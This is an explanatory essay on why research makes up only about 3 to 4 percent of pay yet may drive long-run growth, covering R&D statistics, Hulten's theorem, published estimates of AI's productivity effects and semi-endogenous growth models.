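# Research's small share of wages and its importance for economic growth

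## The claim, and how small research's share of jobs and income is

Research and development (R&D) is organised work to create new knowledge or new products and processes. It includes a university group's study of a protein, a drug company's clinical trials and a car maker's work on its next engine. Rich countries spend roughly 3 percent of national output on R&D and employ between one and two in every hundred workers in it. Yet many growth economists credit the ideas it produces with most of the long-run rise in output per person.

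Official statistics settle most of the first half of the claim. The second half depends on theory, and economists dispute it. Its textbook form is Paul Romer's 1990 model, in which the economy grows as fast as its stock of ideas, and that stock grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group, a US think tank, gives the equation as g = δH, where g is the growth rate, H the number of researchers and δ the efficiency of each. Doubling the number of researchers without changing their efficiency would double the growth rate. But according to the same essay, inventors' share of the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, while productivity growth lagged. Either researchers became less efficient or something else held growth back.

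Measures of AI progress based on wages give little weight to research, even if it drives economic growth. For example, a forecaster may pick the milestone "AI can do half of all tasks, weighted by wages", where each task counts in proportion to its share of all wages paid in the economy. Suppose AI systems already do tasks that account for 20 percent of wages, none of them research, and then take over every research task in the country. If research accounts for 3.5 percent of wages, the measure rises from 20 to 23.5 percent, less than halfway to the milestone. Yet if research drives growth, the economy might by then be on course to grow much faster. AI could also pass 50 percent by doing office, sales and transport work while people still do all the research.

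The best-known people who treat automated science as the decisive event are Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, and Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett instead expect most of AI's value, and most of the extra growth, to come from automating ordinary work across the economy.

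### The economic terms

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. If a bakery's staff work a total of 100 hours and bake 1,000 loaves, their productivity is ten loaves an hour. If the owner then buys a second oven and keeps the same staff, productivity might rise to twelve loaves an hour. Economists call an increase in capital per worker, such as the second oven, "capital deepening".

Then one of the bakers works out how to prove the dough faster, and the same people with the same ovens make 13.2 loaves an hour. Economists attribute that last 10 percent to total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that measured labour and capital do not explain. Because TFP is a residual, it includes new ideas, better management, measurement errors and anything else that the two measured inputs miss.

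An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 percent. If a bakery's workers put in 1 percent more hours with the same ovens and produce 0.6 percent more bread, the elasticity of output with respect to labour is 0.6. Erdil and Barnett use the same figure for the US economy. In standard models with competitive markets, an input's elasticity equals its share of income, so 0.6 implies that workers receive about 60 percent of national income.

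If rival bakeries copy the faster method, their gain is a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to people who didn't pay for it. Spillovers are the main reason research could matter more than its payroll suggests, because the firm that pays for an idea has no incentive to count what others gain from it.

The last distinction is between a level effect and a growth effect. A level effect is a one-time gain. The faster method raises the bakery's output by 10 percent, and output then grows at its old pace, so thirty years later it is still 10 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. A growth effect is a lasting rise in the growth rate itself. If the bakery improved its methods by 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent, its output after thirty years would be about 34 percent higher than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would still be widening. Much of the disagreement about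 automated research is over which of the two effects it would bring, and for how long.

### What counts as R&D

*Business R&D Performance in the United States Increases to $722 Billion* gives the official US definition of research and development (R&D). The report comes from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), the federal agency that measures research. It defines R&D as "creative and systematic work undertaken in order to increase the stock of knowledge" and to find new applications for it. This includes basic research, which seeks knowledge with no immediate commercial use in view; applied research, which aims at a specific problem or commercial objective; and development, which draws on existing knowledge and experience, adds to it, and directs the result towards new processes or better products.

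Most American R&D is development. NCSES's *U.S. R&D Totaled $937 Billion in 2023* (2026) reports that of the 937 billion dollars of R&D performed in the United States that year, 625 billion went to development, 174 billion to applied research and 138 billion to basic research. Basic research, the part closest to what most people mean by science, is therefore about half a percent of gross domestic product (GDP). Firms spent more than that on software, whether as a product or inside other products. It accounted for about 286 billion dollars of the R&D they both paid for and carried out, according to NCSES's *Business Enterprise Research and Development Survey aggregate estimates, by questionnaire reference*. That estimate is rough, because the agency filled in or reweighted more than half of it to make up for missing answers. Even so, around a third of American R&D appears to be software work,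 so an AI system that wrote software well but discovered nothing would already be doing a good part of "research" in the statistical sense.

Statisticians in most countries count R&D staff using the Frascati Manual, a handbook from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The manual divides these staff into researchers, technicians and other support staff. Researchers include scientists as well as managers and engineers who design and oversee R&D projects (OECD, 2026). The usual unit is the full-time equivalent, which Our World in Data's *Researchers in R&D per million people* (2026) defines as the hours a person spends on R&D divided by the hours in a normal working year. A professor who spends 40 percent of her time on research and the rest on teaching counts as 0.4.

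### Spending and jobs

In the United States, business-funded R&D equalled 2.54 percent of GDP in 2024 and federally funded R&D 0.63 percent. Universities, states and charities paid for the rest. Business funded 75 percent of all R&D (592 of 792 billion dollars at constant prices), so total R&D was about 3.4 percent of GDP. These figures are estimates that depend partly on what firms expected to spend. SSTI's *Useful Stats* reports that the later survey of actual business spending found 765 billion dollars for 2024, up 6.9 percent from 2023.

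The OECD area spent 2.7 percent of GDP on R&D in 2024, a share that has not changed since 2020. OECD figures range from 2.1 percent in the European Union to 5.1 percent in Korea and 6.8 percent in Israel. China has caught up with the OECD average. It spent 3.93 trillion yuan on R&D in 2025, or 2.8 percent of GDP, according to Global Times' *China's R&D spending up 8.2 pct in 2025* (2026).

R&D's share of employment is smaller than its share of spending. In the average OECD country, R&D staff of all kinds made up almost 1.6 percent of employment in 2024. Researchers alone made up 1.1 percent, up from 0.8 percent in 2015. Among countries with data for the whole economy, only Austria, Belgium, Denmark, Finland and Korea have more than 2 percent of their workers in R&D.

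American firms employed the equivalent of 1.95 million full-time R&D staff in 2023, of whom 1.3 million were researchers. The country has about 160 million workers, so there are about 8 business researchers per thousand workers. Businesses carry out 77 percent of American R&D, measured by spending. If universities and government laboratories employ as many researchers per dollar as businesses do, the national figure is 10 or 11 per thousand, about the OECD average. It is probably somewhat higher, because university researchers tend to cost less than those in industry.

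China has the largest R&D workforce in the world, with 7.95 million full-time equivalents in 2025 according to Science and Technology Daily's *China's Capacity for Sci-tech Innovation Greatly Enhanced* (2026), up from 5.24 million in 2020. But only 42 percent of Chinese R&D staff are researchers, against an average of 68 percent across the OECD and the EU. Dividing China's GDP of 140.19 trillion yuan by its output per worker of 184,413 yuan, both from the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报* (2026), gives roughly 760 million workers. This estimate could be off by several percent because output per worker is at 2020 prices and GDP is not. On that basis, China has between 4 and 5 researchers per thousand workers.

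| | United States | OECD | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending, share of GDP | 3.4% (2024) | 2.7% (2024) | 2.8% (2025) |
| R&D staff per thousand workers | 12, business only (2023) | 16 (2024) | 10 to 11 (2025) |
| Researchers per thousand workers | 8, business only (2023) | 11 (2024) | 4 to 5 (2025) |
| Research pay as a share of all pay (estimate) | 3 to 4% | 2 to 3% | 2 to 3% |

The OECD job figures are simple averages across countries, in which Estonia weighs as much as Japan.

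### From spending to wages

The last row of the table takes some arithmetic, because R&D budgets also buy equipment, materials and outside services. The share of research in all pay is

(R&D spending ÷ GDP) × (research pay ÷ R&D spending) ÷ (all pay ÷ GDP).

For the United States, the first term is 3.4 percent and the last is about 0.6, the labour share given above. The middle term comes from the 2023 survey of business R&D. Firms spent 681 billion dollars of their own money on R&D in the United States. Of this, 339 billion went on salaries, wages and benefits, 83 billion on pay in company stock, and 28 billion on temporary and leased staff. Materials took 37 billion, and depreciation of buildings and equipment 24 billion. Another 45 billion went to contractors and partners who did R&D for the firms. Some of that 45 billion was also spent on pay, which the pay figures above don't include,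 so it makes sense to try the calculation with the 45 billion excluded from the total as well.

| What counts as research pay | Share of R&D spending | Share of all US pay |
|---|---|---|
| Salaries, wages and benefits | 50% | 2.8% |
| The same plus stock | 62% | 3.5% |
| The same plus stock and temporary staff, with bought-in R&D left out of the total | 71% | 4.0% |

In dollars, research pay comes to somewhere between 500 and 700 billion a year, out of total labour income of about 17.5 trillion.

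The weakest step is assuming that the fraction of R&D spending that goes to pay in business also holds for universities and government laboratories. Other evidence at least gives a similar fraction. American firms with one to nine employees spent 4.0 of their 7.1 billion dollars of domestic R&D cost on salaries, wages and benefits, or 56 percent, according to NCSES's *Annual Business Survey aggregate R&D estimates*. British firms spend more than half of their R&D money on wages, according to the National Centre for Universities and Business's *The latest figures on Business Enterprise R&D (BERD) paint a nuanced picture* (2025).

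Research's share of pay can also be checked using headcounts. American firms paid about 388 billion dollars in salaries and benefits for R&D in 2023, including R&D that others funded. That is close to 200,000 dollars for each of 1.95 million full-time equivalents, or about 240,000 with stock. Average labour income across the whole economy is around 110,000 dollars per worker, so R&D staff cost about twice the average. If they make up 1.6 percent of the workforce, as in the average OECD country, they should receive a little over 3 percent of all pay, which roughly matches the result of the other method.

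Erdil and Barnett give a higher figure. They say the US spends about 20 times as much on labour in general as on labour in explicit R&D, which would make research nearly 5 percent of pay, but they do not show how they reached that ratio. Total labour income is about 18 times the whole R&D budget, so they may have counted all R&D spending as wages. If only pay is counted, the ratio is between 25 and 35. The difference barely affects their argument, and a smaller research payroll would, if anything, strengthen it.

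The estimates for the OECD and China use the American pay fraction and labour share, which is a strong assumption for China. The National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Communiqué on National Expenditures on Science and Technology in 2024* puts R&D spending at 480,000 yuan per full-time R&D worker. If half of that were pay, a Chinese R&D worker would cost about 240,000 yuan. That would be a bit more than twice average labour income if workers there also receive 60 percent of output, which is plausible but doesn't confirm the assumption.

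### What the definition leaves out

Plenty of work that makes an economy more productive falls outside R&D. If a machine operator finds a quicker way to load a press, R&D surveys will not record the improvement unless the firm ran a systematic project to find it. They also leave out a manager's work reorganising a warehouse. Much design work changes how a product looks or feels without adding to knowledge, so it does not meet the definition of R&D. A start-up founder may spend a few months on a prototype, which counts as R&D, and then years finding customers, suppliers and staff, which does not. Erdil and Barnett mention better management and learning by doing among the sources of productivity growth outside R&D.

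Firms themselves are unsure which spending counts as R&D. In the 2023 survey, some removed spending they had earlier reported as R&D, because it did not meet the definition, and NCSES describes the resulting fall in measured US R&D as meaningful. The main survey also excludes firms with fewer than ten employees, but this has little effect on the total. In a separate survey of selected industries, those firms reported $7.1 billion of domestic R&D, about 1 percent of what larger firms do.

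A wider definition would include everyone in a technical profession. Science and engineering professionals made up 3.7 percent of employment across OECD countries in 2024, and information technology professionals, most of them software developers and analysts, made up another 3.1 percent. Together they are about 7 percent of workers, more than four times the share of R&D staff. They exceed 10 percent in Finland, Israel, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden, and are below 3 percent in Colombia, Mexico and Türkiye. If they earn 1.5 to 2 times the average wage, they receive 10 to 14 percent of all pay.

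That range includes engineers who inspect bridges and programmers who keep payroll systems running, few of whom create new knowledge. It also leaves out people who can contribute new knowledge, such as laboratory technicians, product designers, managers and the machine operator with the press. Contributions like the operator's could be large in total. If everyone outside R&D spent 5 percent of their paid time finding better ways to do their jobs, that time would cost more than the entire R&D payroll. The 5 percent is only an illustration, and R&D surveys do not measure the true figure. But the possibility is a reason to be careful with the word "research" in the claim that research drives growth, because a wider meaning makes the claim easier to believe and less surprising.

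### Counting tasks instead of wages

Some AI milestones count every task or occupation equally and ignore pay. Their usual source is O*NET, a US government database that lists the tasks of each occupation. Erdil and Barnett used its list of 14 tasks for medical scientists, which includes planning studies of disease, preparing tissue samples, handling toxic materials safely, applying for grants and teaching. They then looked at 12 common research occupations in all.

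O*NET describes roughly 900 occupations in detail, so 12 of them make up a little over 1 percent. The share depends heavily on which occupations are included. A list of every kind of scientist and engineer would probably make up somewhat under a tenth, because the database divides technical work finely, with separate entries for occupations such as hydrologists, geneticists and fuel cell engineers. This count gives an occupation with a few thousand workers the same weight as retail sales, which has millions.

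Counting tasks within occupations does not solve the problem. Grant applications and teaching would count as research because medical scientists do them, while software development, which accounts for so much of R&D spending, would not count unless developers were classified as researchers. Depending on how occupations are classified, research could make up anywhere from 1 percent to nearly 10 percent of a task-count milestone, with no change in anyone's work or pay.

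## Estimates that weight automation by wage shares

Economists weight tasks by pay because pay is a rough measure of what an hour of each task is worth. If a firm pays its accountants 60 dollars an hour and its cleaners 20, a tool that saves 100 hours of accounting frees 6,000 dollars' worth of work, while one that saves 100 hours of cleaning frees 2,000. The two tools would look equally useful if economists counted only hours or tasks. The argument assumes that employers hire for each task until one more hour adds only as much value as it costs in wages.

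### Hulten's theorem

The economist Charles Hulten turned this reasoning into a general result in 1978. If one activity becomes slightly more productive, total output rises by that gain times the activity's share of the economy, even with no extra labour or capital. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, writes it as

d log TFP = share × d log A,

where A is productivity in the activity and "d log" means a small proportional change. For a task that people do, the share is labour's share of output times the task's share of wages.

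Suppose a task accounts for 10 percent of the economy's costs and people get 1 percent better at it. The country can then produce what it did before with 0.1 percent fewer inputs, and use the spare inputs elsewhere. In competitive markets, an extra dollar's worth of inputs adds about a dollar of output wherever firms use it, so the task's share of costs is enough to work out the gain without knowing where the spare inputs go.

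The theorem has several conditions. The change must be small, because a large change alters the share itself. Prices must be competitive, so that pay matches what the work adds. If the only hospital in a town underpays its nurses, their wages understate their contribution. There must be no spillovers, since pay reflects only what the work is worth to the employer. The theorem also compares output before and after a change within a single period, so it leaves out any effect of this year's work on next year's productivity.

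Now suppose AI doubles productivity in tasks that account for 30 percent of wages, and wages are 60 percent of output. The tasks' share of output is 0.6 × 0.3, or 18 percent. Doubling is not a small change, so economists treat it as a long series of small ones. About 70 successive gains of 1 percent double productivity, and each raises output by roughly 0.18 percent, provided the share stays at 18 percent throughout. The total is

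0.6 × 0.3 × ln 2 ≈ 0.125,

or 12.5 log points (hundredths of a natural logarithm), which is a rise of 13 percent. This is a level effect. If it arrives evenly over ten years, growth is about 1.25 points a year higher for that decade and then returns to its old rate.

For research, at 3 percent of wages, the same calculation is 0.6 × 0.03 × ln 2 ≈ 0.0125. Doubling the productivity of every researcher in the country would produce a one-time increase in output of about 1.3 percent. At 4 percent of wages, the top of the American range, the increase would be 1.7 percent.

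### Estimates of AI's effect on output

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu 2025) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving. According to Adhikari, tasks that AI could do make up just under 20 percent of wages, and Acemoglu assumed that only about one in four would be worth automating. That leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks within ten years (Cunningham 2025, *Forecasts of AI growth extended*). Acemoglu's cost saving of 27 percent is the average from two experiments in 2022 and 2023. In one, professional writers with an AI tool finished about 40 percent faster, and in the other, call-centre workers resolved 14 percent more issues an hour. The result is a rise in TFP of about 0.62 percent over ten years, or 0.06 percentage points a year.

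Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, apply the same formula using their own reading of the evidence. Their estimate, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) report it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, is about 0.7 percentage points of TFP growth a year, more than ten times Acemoglu's. Smaller differences in several inputs can produce a gap this large because the formula multiplies them. If the share of tasks exposed, the fraction worth automating and the saving per task all double, the result is eight times as large. Aghion and Bunel also make a separate estimate by analogy with past technological revolutions, without using tasks, and expect AI to add 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points a year.

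The OECD economists Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief reviewed the wider literature in 2024. *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2025) reports that the projections ranged from 0.12 percentage points of extra labour productivity growth a year, from Acemoglu, to 3.5 points, from the consultancy McKinsey. Because some of the original studies projected TFP and others labour productivity, the OECD economists multiplied TFP gains by 1.5 to make the two comparable, as they explain in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence* (2024). Higher TFP makes new equipment more profitable, so firms add capital and output per worker rises further. With this adjustment, the 12.5 log points in the example above would become nearly 19.

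Bontadini and colleagues also give a rough version of the three economists' own arithmetic. If about 30 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, firms profitably automate 20 percent of those, and costs fall by 30 percent, the result is 0.18 points of TFP growth a year over a decade. The OECD study *Miracle or Myth* has a higher range, 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract reproduced in himaginary's *奇跡か伝説か* (2025). The study also predicts large differences between sectors, with very little gain in farming and fishing.

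Anthropic's Economic Index report of January 2026 relies on records of actual use instead of experiments, drawing on a million conversations with the company's AI model Claude from one week in November 2025. For each task, Claude estimated how long a person would need alone and how long the user took with AI. The speedup, the ratio of the two times, was about 9 for requests that take a high-school education to understand and 12 for those that take a college degree. Anthropic then added up the logarithms of the speedups, weighted by wages, and assumed no change in tasks for which it had no data. By this method, AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth for a decade.

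Two adjustments cut that figure. Claude often fails, and when Anthropic scaled each gain by the task's success rate, the estimate fell to 1.2 points for its consumer app and 1.0 for software that calls the model directly. The second adjustment accounts for bottlenecks, since a teacher may prepare lessons faster with AI and still spend the same hours in the classroom. When Anthropic also treated the tasks within each occupation as hard to substitute for one another, the estimates fell to 0.8 and 0.6.

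| Estimate | Main inputs | Added growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Just under 20% of wages exposed, a quarter of that worth automating, 27% saved | 0.06 (TFP) |
| Filippucci, Gal and Schief, rough arithmetic | 30% of tasks exposed, a fifth of those automated, 30% saved | 0.18 (TFP) |
| Aghion and Bunel | Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence | 0.7 (TFP) |
| Anthropic, unadjusted | Observed use, speedups of roughly 9 to 12 | 1.8 (labour productivity) |
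| Anthropic, adjusted for failures | The same, scaled by success rates | 1.0 to 1.2 (labour productivity) |
| Anthropic, adjusted for failures and bottlenecks | The same, with tasks as complements | 0.6 to 0.8 (labour productivity) |

Anthropic's headline figure depends heavily on which tasks are counted. It includes only tasks that appeared at least 200 times in the sample, a cutoff the company chose because it reproduced an earlier estimate of 1.8 points. With a cutoff of 15, the same method gives about 5 points a year. The speedups are also Claude's own guesses, and people tend to bring Claude tasks they expect it to do well. Acemoglu's experiments avoid both of these problems, but they tested models that are now several generations old.

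Adhikari seems wrong to attribute almost the whole gap between Acemoglu's and Anthropic's estimates to the speedups. He reasons that both studies have AI reaching 18 to 20 percent of wages, but Acemoglu also assumes that only one task in four is worth automating. This cuts his estimate by a factor of four, and Anthropic's estimate has no such step. Adhikari's inputs also don't reproduce Anthropic's result. A tenfold speedup in tasks with 19 percent of wages would add about 44 log points to labour productivity over ten years, while Anthropic's 1.8 points a year adds up to only 18. The tasks Anthropic counts must account for less of the wage bill than Adhikari suggests, or have a much lower average speedup.

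The formula is also easy to misuse when speedups are large. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) multiplies 19.9 percent of tasks by a productivity boost of 175.1 percent and a labour share of 57 percent to get 20 percent growth over a decade. But Hulten's theorem uses the logarithm of the improvement. If the boost makes workers 2.75 times as productive, the logarithm is about 1.01 and the gain is 12 percent.

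### Unlimited free software

The calculation with ln 2 assumes that a task keeps its share of spending however cheap it becomes, but often it won't. If a restaurant could get unlimited free salt, it would not serve many more meals. When tasks are complements like this, a task's share shrinks as it gets cheaper, and each further improvement adds less. Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1 percent. At σ = 1 the shares stay constant, and below 1 the input that gets cheaper loses share.

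In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) considers the extreme case of a country with infinite software. Software is 2 percent of US GDP, and he concludes that the country would be just 2 percent richer.

His rule is that unlimited output of a task raises GDP by about the task's share of GDP. More exactly, output is multiplied by 1/(1 − s), where s is the share, so for software the multiplier is 1/0.98, or 1.02. The formula follows from the production function that Jones and Tonetti use, if σ is 0.5 and other inputs stay where they are. Call software X and everything else Z, each measured in units that allow for its productivity. At σ = 0.5, output Y satisfies

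1/Y = 1/X + 1/Z.

Software's share of GDP, s, is Y/X, so 1/Z equals (1 − s)/Y. If X becomes infinite, 1/X falls to zero and output equals Z, which is Y/(1 − s).

For other elasticities below 1, the multiplier is (1 − s) raised to the power −σ/(1 − σ), and the results differ enormously.

| What becomes unlimited | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software, 2% of GDP | +0.5% | +2% | +8% |
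| Tasks with 30% of wages, 18% of GDP | +5% | +22% | +121% |
| Half of all inputs | +19% | +100% | 16 times as much output |

The bottom left figure also appears in Jones's published article. Conversable Economist (2026), a blog by the managing editor of the journal that published the article, reports Jones's calculation that GDP would rise by 19 percent if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. That fits an elasticity of 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives for Jones's model. At that elasticity, free software would raise output by only half a percent. But all these figures leave out any gain from moving programmers to other work. At σ = 0.5, output would rise by about 4 percent if everything the country now spends on making software went into other tasks.

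Jones's evidence that tasks are complements comes from computers. A phone holds about 100 million times as many transistors as the machines of the early 1970s, yet information technology's share of US value added has stayed between about 3 and 4.5 percent since 1985. This counts against the idea that cheap computing can replace everything else, but it is weaker evidence for an elasticity as low as 0.5. At that elasticity, a hundredfold fall in the price of computing should cut its share to about a tenth of its previous level, other things equal. Such a stable share suggests an elasticity nearer 1, or a steady supply of new uses. Bayesian Investor objects instead that AI may be general enough to take over the weak links. In the formula, s would then grow towards 1, and the multiplier would have no upper limit.

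In Jones's model with Tonetti, ideas are the source of long-run growth, and the formula applies to tasks that produce ordinary goods. If research replaced software in the formula, at 3 percent of wages or 1.8 percent of output, unlimited research would make the country about 2 percent richer, but Jones does not draw that conclusion.

### Where research breaks the conditions

The theorem assumes no spillovers, but if a researcher finds a better battery chemistry and rival firms copy it, her pay doesn't include the rivals' gains and so understates the value of her research. Pay can also overstate the value of research, as when a drug company develops a near copy of a rival's product mainly to take its customers. Most economists think the spillovers are larger than this second effect.

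Covering only a single period is a bigger problem, because research can stay useful for years. An accountant has to close the books again every month, but the battery chemistry still works ten years later, when other people may have built on it. The output of a research task therefore depends on all the research that came before. Wages in one year can reflect some of this future value, because firms invest in research for later profits. But they reflect only the part that the firm expects to keep, and the firm discounts profits that are far off.

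Ideas are also nonrival, meaning any number of people can use one at the same time. An extra hour of baking makes bread for a few customers, while an improved way of proving dough can raise output in every bakery. Nonrivalry conflicts with the condition of competitive prices too. Using an idea once more costs almost nothing, so under perfect competition its price would fall to almost nothing and no firm could recover what it spent finding it. Companies therefore rely on patents, secrecy or a head start, all of which keep prices above cost.

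Full automation of research would also violate the condition that changes be small, but the error could be in the opposite direction. Research consists of many tasks. If AI can plan experiments but people must still run them, unlimited planning may add little, for the same reason that unlimited software adds little.

Acemoglu states that his result holds so long as AI works through cost savings and productivity improvements at the level of tasks. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that this leaves out the most important channels, and argues that even a shift towards more computing power per researcher could double the growth rate of productivity. That claim depends on how much research responds to computing and how much growth responds to research, and wage shares measure neither. But the objection identifies a real limit of the 0.06-point estimate, which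 measures only what AI adds by making existing work cheaper.

### Adding faster innovation

In *Machines of Mind*, a 2023 Brookings Institution essay, Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek handle the problem by counting the wage-weighted gain as a one-time rise in the level of output and adding a separate effect on growth. AI also makes scientists, engineers and other people who produce new ideas more productive, so productivity rises faster each year.

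Even a weak effect through the second channel can outweigh research's share of the first. Suppose again that AI doubles researchers' productivity, which by Hulten's theorem raises output once, by 1.3 percent. If the extra ideas also raise growth from 2 percent a year to 2.2 percent, the faster growth alone makes output 2 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, and 6 percent higher after thirty. The gain from faster growth exceeds the one-time gain in the seventh year. This comparison assumes that the faster growth lasts, and growth theory gives reasons to doubt that it would.

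Bontadini and colleagues add a related distinction to growth accounting, which divides past growth among its causes. They separate an "upstream" sector, which produces software, research, designs and other business knowledge, from a "downstream" sector that uses this knowledge to make final goods. AI raises productivity upstream, which adds to output in proportion to that sector's size. It also gives downstream firms more and better knowledge, which raises output further. The upstream sector includes much more than R&D and makes up 10 to 15 percent of GDP. Their central estimate is that AI will add up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe.

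They also argue that AI is already visible in American statistics, because software and the research behind it account for half of the 2 percent annual growth in business labour productivity from 2017 to 2024. This inference is doubtful because most software that firms used in those years had little to do with machine learning, and an accounting of software can't isolate the part that did.

### Questions that wage shares can answer

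For ordinary work, wage shares remain a good guide to how much a speedup will add to output over the next few years. If AI halves the time that insurers spend on claims, the benefit goes mostly to insurers and their customers, and next year's claims still need processing. For large speedups, the estimate should also account for bottlenecks.

Wage shares also indicate how much of each group's pay is exposed to automation. Workers whose tasks account for 30 percent of wages have ten times as much pay exposed as those whose tasks account for 3 percent, regardless of how much each group's work contributes to growth. Wage shares also indicate how much AI companies can earn by replacing existing staff. American employers pay R&D workers roughly 500 to 700 billion dollars a year, and they would not pay much more than that for AI systems that did only the same work, even if the resulting ideas were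 worth several times as much to the rest of the world.

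## What growth theory says about research

Wages reflect what an hour of research is worth to the employer who pays for it. Paul Romer's model and its successors include the value of an idea once everyone can use it, so research contributes much more to growth in these models than its share of wages suggests.

### Why ideas give increasing returns

If a country builds a copy of every bakery, with the same ovens and equally skilled staff, its bread output should double. Economists call this constant returns to scale. The new bakeries can use the old recipes because ideas are nonrival, meaning that any number of places can use them at once. If the country also finds better recipes, output more than doubles. Romer argued that nonrivalry leads to these increasing returns.

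Jones (2021) points out in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* that income per person depends on capital per person and on the total stock of ideas, rather than ideas per person, because people don't have to divide ideas among themselves.

An idea is worth more in a larger economy. Suppose it costs a million dollars to find a better way of proving dough, and the new method saves each bakery 1,000 dollars a year. In a country with 500 bakeries, the savings cover the cost in two years. With 50,000 bakeries, they cover it in about a week. The research is the same in both countries and might cost the same in salaries.

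### The semi-endogenous model

Jones turns this reasoning into a small model. Its first equation is for output:

Y = A^σ × L_Y

Y is output, A is the stock of ideas and L_Y is the number of people who make goods. The exponent σ measures how strongly ideas raise output. It is not the elasticity of substitution, which the last section also called σ. If σ is 1, a 10 percent larger stock of ideas lets the same workers make 10 percent more. Doubling the workers alone doubles output, and doubling both workers and ideas quadruples it.

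The second equation is the idea production function, which relates research effort and existing knowledge to the rate of new ideas:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

R is the number of researchers. The exponent λ allows for duplication, as when two laboratories race to the same discovery and the slower one adds nothing. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate of ideas if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 percent if λ is 0.5.

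The other exponent, β, measures how quickly improvements get harder as knowledge accumulates. If λ is 1 and the stock of ideas doubles, a 1 percent improvement takes eight times as much research as before when β is 3, but only 15 percent more when β is 0.2.

The rest of the model divides up the population:

R + L_Y = L, and R = s × L

The population L grows at a constant rate n, and a fixed share s of it does research. Jones doesn't model how firms or governments choose s, because the main result holds without such a model.

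To find long-run growth, suppose that ideas grow at a constant rate. The right-hand side of the idea production function must then be constant too, so R^λ has to grow exactly as fast as A^β. Researchers are a fixed share of the population, so R^λ grows at λ × n. A^β grows at β times the growth rate of ideas. Setting the two equal gives

growth rate of A = λ × n ÷ β.

Output per person is A^σ × (1 − s), and s is constant, so output per person grows σ times as fast as ideas:

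growth of output per person = (λ × σ ÷ β) × n = γ × n.

γ measures how strongly research raises income in the long run. Jones uses a value of 1/3. If the population grows by 1 percent a year, income per person eventually grows by a third of a percent a year, far below the 2 percent Americans are used to. In this model, growth could be faster in the past partly because the share of people in research was rising.

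Economists call the model "semi-endogenous" because growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on population growth, which the model takes as given. Better education cannot make up forever for a lack of growth in the number of researchers. Each extra year of schooling might make a researcher 5 percent more productive, but these gains end when schooling stops getting longer. Machines that added to research effort year after year could sustain growth in the model as population growth does.

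### More research raises the level of income

The share of people in research, s, does not appear in the formula for long-run growth. It affects the level of income instead. Along the long-run path, income per person is proportional to

(1 − s) × s^γ × L^γ.

Suppose a country moves from 1 percent of its people in research to 2 percent and stays there. With γ = 1/3, the term s^γ rises by 26 percent. The term (1 − s) falls by 1 percent, because fewer people are making goods. Income ends up about 25 percent higher than it would otherwise have been. Growth is faster during the transition, which can take decades, and then returns to its old rate. A country could keep growth high for a long time by continually raising the share of people in research, but that share can't exceed 100 percent.

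The same formula implies that long-run income would be highest with a quarter of the population in research. Moving from 1 percent to 25 percent would more than double long-run income, which shows that a level effect can be large. The 25 percent figure is not suitable as a policy target, though, because the formula assumes that the millionth researcher is as able as the first and ignores how long the benefits take to arrive.

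Long-run growth depends on research, even though increasing research's share of the economy does not change the long-run growth rate. Without research, no new ideas would appear and growth would stop. If ideas currently raise output by 1 percent a year and all research ended today, output in thirty years would be 26 percent lower than it would otherwise have been, and the gap would keep widening.

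If the number of researchers stayed constant, growth would keep falling but never reach zero. With β = 3, it would fall from 1 percent a year to half a percent after 33 years. Jones shows that if the number of researchers shrank, the stock of ideas would approach a ceiling. With λ = 1 and a research workforce shrinking by 1 percent a year, that ceiling would be 59 percent above today's stock.

### Models in which more research permanently raises growth

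In Romer's 1990 model, growth is proportional to the number of researchers and β is zero, so a larger share of people in research permanently raises the growth rate. Romer recognised that discovery might get harder as knowledge accumulated, but he saw no sign of this in recent history, according to Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*.

Two other well-known models of the time, by Gene Grossman and Elhanan Helpman and by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, treat ideas as steps up a quality ladder, each improving a product by a constant percentage. If every step takes the same effort, these models also have β = 0, and more research means permanently faster growth.

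The two kinds of model differ less over a decade than over a century. Suppose ideas grow by 1 percent a year and research effort doubles. In Romer's model, growth rises permanently to 2 percent, so output is 11 percent higher after ten years than it would otherwise have been, 35 percent higher after thirty and 172 percent higher after a hundred. In Jones's model, with the values used below, the gains are 8 percent after ten years and 17 percent after thirty, and they never exceed 26 percent.

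Because growth has not sped up as the number of researchers has risen, later theorists tried to keep β = 0 by applying it to each product line separately. In their models, a larger economy has more product lines, so a growing research workforce is spread across more lines and growth stays steady. A higher share of people in research would still raise growth permanently, because each line would get more researchers. Aggregate data alone can't rule this out, so testing it requires data on individual products and firms.

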